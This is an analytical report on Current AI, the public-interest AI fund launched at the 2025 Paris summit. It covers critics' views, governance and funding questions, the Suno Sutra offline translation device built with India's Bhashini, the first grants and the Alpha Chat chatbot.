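Some of the harshest criticism was about the summit and had little to do with Current AI. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp said the meeting had missed its chance to challenge the belief that bigger AI is better. They objected to the billions for infrastructure but welcomed Current AI as an encouraging sign of where some of the money was going. Their preference for targeted tools over massive general-purpose models is very close to the Charter's.

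They judged the summit's coalition for sustainable AI much more harshly, calling it window-dressing because it had no enforceable obligations. The Charter has none either, so by their own standard they might have waited for the June deadline before giving Current AI much credit.

The complaints about safety were more serious. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI told Transformer that the draft Statement was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". At Seoul, governments had agreed to work out the level of capability at which frontier AI would pose severe risks, and saw Paris as the next step, but the draft did not mention such thresholds. The final text praises the two earlier summits and notes the companies' voluntary commitments, but does not add to them. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, urged countries not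 to sign. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) that the summit had demoted safety to "an afterthought" just as AI capabilities were accelerating.

Little in the Charter answers this objection. Its endorsers wanted independent auditing and accountability at every stage, which would help with biased or careless systems. Tisné's argument that small models are easier to deploy safely concerns the same kind of harm. Neither addresses the misuse of the most advanced models or the loss of control over them. But Current AI, which gives grants for datasets, was never going to regulate frontier AI, and some of the summit's critics saw no conflict between welcoming it and wanting more done on safety. Nick Moës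 of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, called the Platform "promising" while asking for stronger international efforts against systemic risks. Reich was encouraged by another new non-profit, ROOST, which was to provide free, open-source safety tools. The objection therefore holds against the summit's organisers, but it counts against Current AI only if its launch replaced action on safety. France had decided to move the agenda away from frontier risks well before the launch.

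### Google among the core partners

The most direct objection was that companies might steer a fund meant to offer an alternative to them. Strait expected Current AI to face conflicting pressure from its funders and thought much would depend on who sat on its board. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the fund would need a wide range of funding to avoid corporate capture and would have to be very open about its aims and spending. She also warned of "public interest washing". Nyalleng Moorosi of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who used to work at Google, worried that unclear contracts could leave a public project locked in to a private company's cloud, with no certainty about who owns the data.

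Current AI did fairly well on Marcus's first test, since its core partners were a mix of government, companies and philanthropies. It did badly on the second because it had not disclosed each partner's share. Strait's question had no answer while Current AI had no named board.

Google probably did not set the agenda, since the French AI Commission had proposed its fund almost a year earlier, but the programme suited Google well enough. In the Charter, the governments promised to participate so that the public interest would prevail in the initiative's "mission, governance and impact". The Charter included no rule on conflicts of interest and no limit on how much one donor could give. In 2026, The Next Web still described Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, as a backer. A better test of Current AI's independence would be whether it ever funded something that Google would prefer it not to fund,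 such as an outside audit of Gemini. As of February 2025, it had not announced any grants.

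## What became of the launch promises, March 2025 to December 2026

Current AI took almost a year after its launch to find a permanent chief executive. It announced an interim committee on Bluesky on 13 May 2025 and advertised there for "an initial CEO" on 16 July (Current AI, 2025). Ayah Bdeir took the job in January 2026. She had run Mozilla's AI strategy and earlier founded littleBits, a maker of educational electronics. She had also spent 15 years in open-source hardware, which helps explain the first thing Current AI built under her.

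Tisné became chair of the board. Current AI's *Making AI for everyone* (2026), an invitation to an event in New Delhi that February, lists him as chair and "Founder". He still led the AI Collaborative, according to the event transcript in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026), so his double role continued. Such arrangements are common enough in young non-profits, but this one did not provide the distance from funders that critics had wanted at the launch. It remains unclear whether Google or Salesforce also has a seat on the board.

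### Is the $400 million of 2026 new money?

Current AI's total commitments almost certainly did not grow between its launch and July 2026. The Next Web reported that month that they "now top $400m", but Current AI was already "backed by over $400 million" when it advertised for a chief executive a year earlier, and Lomas had written "$400M+" at the launch. The funders in the 2026 account are also familiar from the launch, so the total appears to be the original pledges restated.

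It is still unclear whether Current AI raised 400 million dollars or euros. Abhishek Singh, the Indian official who organised the Delhi summit, said dollars when he spoke there, then corrected himself to euros. At the exchange rate of the launch week, €400 million was about $413 million, which is consistent with "over $400 million". The French foreign ministry also gave the sum in euros and may have been right.

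France's €100 million is the only individual share that is public, and some sources give the figure in dollars. France's budget documents, which this report does not examine, could be checked for how much of it the government has paid and over how many years.

Some of the pledged money arrived. ImpactAlpha's *India is a testing ground for ‘good AI’ infrastructure and inclusive applications* traces the funding for Current AI's first device to the pledges that France, the MacArthur and Ford foundations, Salesforce and others made in Paris. The clearest figure for spending is the $3.2 million that Current AI gave to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon in its first round of grants, in June 2026.

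Sixteen months after the launch, the grants amount to 0.8% of $400 million. Total spending must be higher, since the grants exclude staff and the organisation's own products, but there is no public total to compare with the pledges. The late arrival of a chief executive probably explains much of the delay, and a new funder may well choose better projects if it takes its time.

Bdeir's comments on scale are hard to reconcile. In February she told the Delhi audience that the dominant AI companies operate at such a financial scale that "if we don't match it", there is little chance of a real alternative. In July, asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, she answered that "scale is not always the measure" and called judging by scale "the Big Tech paradigm". Both positions are defensible, but the second is more plausible for a dataset in a neglected language than for a rival to the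 leading AI models. By then Current AI was attempting both kinds of project.

There is no documented progress towards the $2.5 billion. *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, an announcement from the Swiss university EPFL, describes Current AI as "mobilizing" that sum over five years, which a reader could easily mistake for money in hand. The original aim, in the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*, was to "raise" it. The change of verb may mean nothing, but in development finance an organisation can "mobilise" money that other people spend alongside it, so the new wording might allow Current AI to count such money towards the total.

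If the five years began at the launch, an even pace would have put commitments at about $700 million by July 2026. Fundraising rarely proceeds evenly, and one large government commitment could raise the total substantially. But if commitments were still at $400 million, Current AI had a little over three and a half years to raise the remaining $2.1 billion. It would need nearly $590 million a year, up from $420 million a year at the start.

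### The ten governments and the June deadline

The governments that endorsed the Paris Charter had promised to identify their contributions by 30 June 2025. No public record has turned up of them doing so, jointly or individually. They may have done so privately, since they had not promised to publish anything. Two days after the deadline, Current AI wrote in a post that it was "honoured to deepen our partnership" with Morocco at a national AI conference in Rabat, but did not say there what either side would contribute.

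A few contributions became visible later. France gave money. Switzerland contributed indirectly, since two of its universities and its national supercomputing centre had developed Apertus, an open language model that Current AI later used. According to EPFL, Current AI chose Apertus after evaluating the available models, so this can hardly be counted as the Swiss government keeping a diplomatic promise. Kenya received support instead, as home to at least one of the first grantees. There is no comparable record for Chile, Finland, Germany, Nigeria or Slovenia.

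India did the most after France, at least in public. It was not on Current AI's launch list, but by the time it hosted the next summit in the series, in February 2026, it had become the first partner to build something with the organisation. Singh recalled asking Tisné what Current AI would do with its money and suggesting that they have something to show at the Delhi summit. Talks with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, were already under way when Bdeir arrived in January. Bhashini contributed language models, engineers and about $110,000 in prize money for developers who improved on what was built.

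### Suno Sutra, a translator and camera in one box

Rest of World's *Open-source AI hardware could weaken Big Tech’s grip on AI* describes the result as a small black device with a microphone, a camera and a screen. The Next Web later called it Suno Sutra. Engineers from Current AI and Bhashini built the prototype in five or six weeks and demonstrated it in New Delhi on 20 February. It works in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection.

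Its main application is for people with impaired vision. The user presses a button and asks aloud about whatever is in front of the camera. Andrew Tergis, Current AI's lead engineer on the project, explained what happens next:

1. A speech recognition model turns the question into text in the user's language.
2. A translation model turns that text into English.
3. A large language model takes the English question together with the camera's image and composes an answer.
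4. The translation model puts the answer into the user's language.
5. A speech model reads it out.

All of this happens on the device, so neither the image nor the question has to leave it. To make the models fit, Bhashini's engineers "quantised" them, storing the numbers inside each model less precisely so that they take up less memory. This usually makes models somewhat less accurate. Shailendra Pal Singh of Bhashini said his team had avoided any loss of accuracy, but he gave no test results during the demonstration.

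On stage, the device correctly identified the wrappers of a Twix, a Milky Way and a KitKat. This was a fairly easy test, since the names are printed on the wrappers in large letters. In an example from ImpactAlpha that is closer to the intended use, a farmer holds up a bottle of crop treatment and asks in Hindi when he needs to spray again, and the device tells him to wait three to five days. A wrong answer could make him lose part of a harvest, so independent accuracy tests would be more useful than another demonstration.

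The English step in the middle is a more interesting weakness. A user can speak Bengali or Tamil to the device, but the model that composes the answer works in English and was presumably trained mostly on English text. Suno Sutra therefore widens access to AI much more than it changes whose knowledge goes into it. At the same event, Abhishek Singh told a story from a film he had seen that shows why this matters. A young woman in the Indian state of Jharkhand is labelling images for an American company, and she marks a worm as "not a pest" because she knows from her local forest that it eats only dying leaves. Her manager insists that it is a pest. Translating the question into her language would not correct the manager or a model trained on his labels.

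For now, engineers are best placed to use the device. Rest of World reported a plan to publish the full designs and building instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and by July The Next Web was describing the device as open-sourced. Anyone with the skills could then load other models onto it or write a new application. The farmer and the blind user would still need someone to make them one. Bdeir said the device's cost, battery life and size, among other things, could improve. The competition for developers was due to open on 25 February. In July, *India's AI hackathon seeks to build local, open-source tech* (Bhattacharya, 2026) covered a hackathon that may have been a continuation of that competition.

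Bdeir justified making hardware by arguing that lock-in starts there. Once start-ups build their products on a device that one company controls, as they did with the iPhone, they come to depend on that company. The prototype runs on Nvidia's Jetson platform, so it still relies on American chips, although Tergis said that the software does not depend on Jetson.

The project also provides some evidence for what Tisné had said about data in 2025. Amitabh Nag, who runs Bhashini, said that the programme started in 2023 without the digital text it needed and had to send people to work with translators to create it. Bhashini later handled about 15 million requests a day on 200 GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models. For these languages, at least, the shortage of data was real, and the Indian programme had done much of the work to address it before Current AI arrived.

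### Data, openness and accountability

The first grants fit data best of the three areas in the launch programme. One project is to produce datasets for more than 50 African languages. Another provides offline tools that keep data about Indigenous communities in the Amazon inside their territory. Language data could serve all the fields named at the launch, but the published accounts do not include a health dataset of the kind Tisné and the summit's organisers had used to make their case.

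The Amazon project also departs from the original idea of data as a public good that anyone can reuse. Bdeir explained the change by pointing out that, for some Indigenous languages, missionaries' Bible translations become training data before the communities have agreed to anything. She accepted that no grantee had fully solved the question of who owns the data.

On openness, Current AI went further than it had promised. It had presented itself mainly as a funder, but Bdeir told Rest of World that it also builds things nobody else will invest in because there is no profit in them. In July 2026 it launched Alpha Chat, an experimental open-source chatbot that ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, had built in seven weeks. The chatbot runs on Apertus, whose developers have published its training data and methods as well as the model. Alpha Chat shows users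 how much time and energy they have spent and which tools it is using, lets them delete all their data with one click, and avoids presenting itself as a person.

These are sensible features, and seven weeks is quick. But a general chatbot is very different from the small, specialised models that Tisné had argued for, and it competes with good products that companies already give away. Alpha Chat was the first milestone in a twelve-month project to build a complete AI product from open components, and the longer-term ambition is to cover everything "from chips to apps". At least one of the ten partners supplied the computing power for Alpha Chat.

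Some of the original backers have become collaborators. Hugging Face contributed to Alpha Chat, and Sakana AI agreed to work with Current AI on an open set of AI tools for Japanese and for communities that the big models don't serve. A partnership is meant to lead to this kind of work, but it also makes the terms of such deals worth publishing.

Current AI has now funded work on accountability. Its first grants, made in June 2026, included tools for auditing AI systems. It is too early to expect results, and it is not yet clear which companies' systems the tools will examine. Current AI has made less progress on being open about its own finances.

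### Tisné's argument a year later

At the launch, Tisné had talked mostly about services and markets. He said in Current AI's press release that AI could transform access to jobs, healthcare and education, and that there was "a critical window" in which to shape it. In Delhi he was more concerned with culture. He said one of the most important questions of the day was whether AI would squash the world's cultures into "a monoculture" or a small number of them. He recalled that French laws in his childhood reserved a share of radio music for songs in French. He had come to think those laws were a good idea, and he asked Bouverot whether AI might need something similar. She wasn't sure about a fixed norm, and preferred the French practice of taxing cinema tickets to pay for new French films.

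The central political aim, an alternative to American and Chinese AI, had changed less. In Delhi, Bouverot joked that she loved San Francisco and Shanghai but did not want AI to take her to one or the other every time she picked up her phone. She defined sovereignty as having a choice and building alternatives, since no country, not even the United States, can make everything itself. This goal is more modest than independence, and a fund of Current AI's size could conceivably contribute to it.

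The cultural argument complicated the case for openness. Tisné brought up the Māori view, as he understood it, that information about Māori culture is part of that culture, which gives the community a claim over how others use it. He thought the hard part was combining open-source software with more controlled data. Bouverot suggested trusted third parties that could, for example, share patients' data with researchers but refuse it to insurers. Singh wanted to decide case by case, according to whether the use served the public or a few corporations. Neither proposal specifies who would decide when a community and its government disagree, a likely problem for a partnership that works with both.
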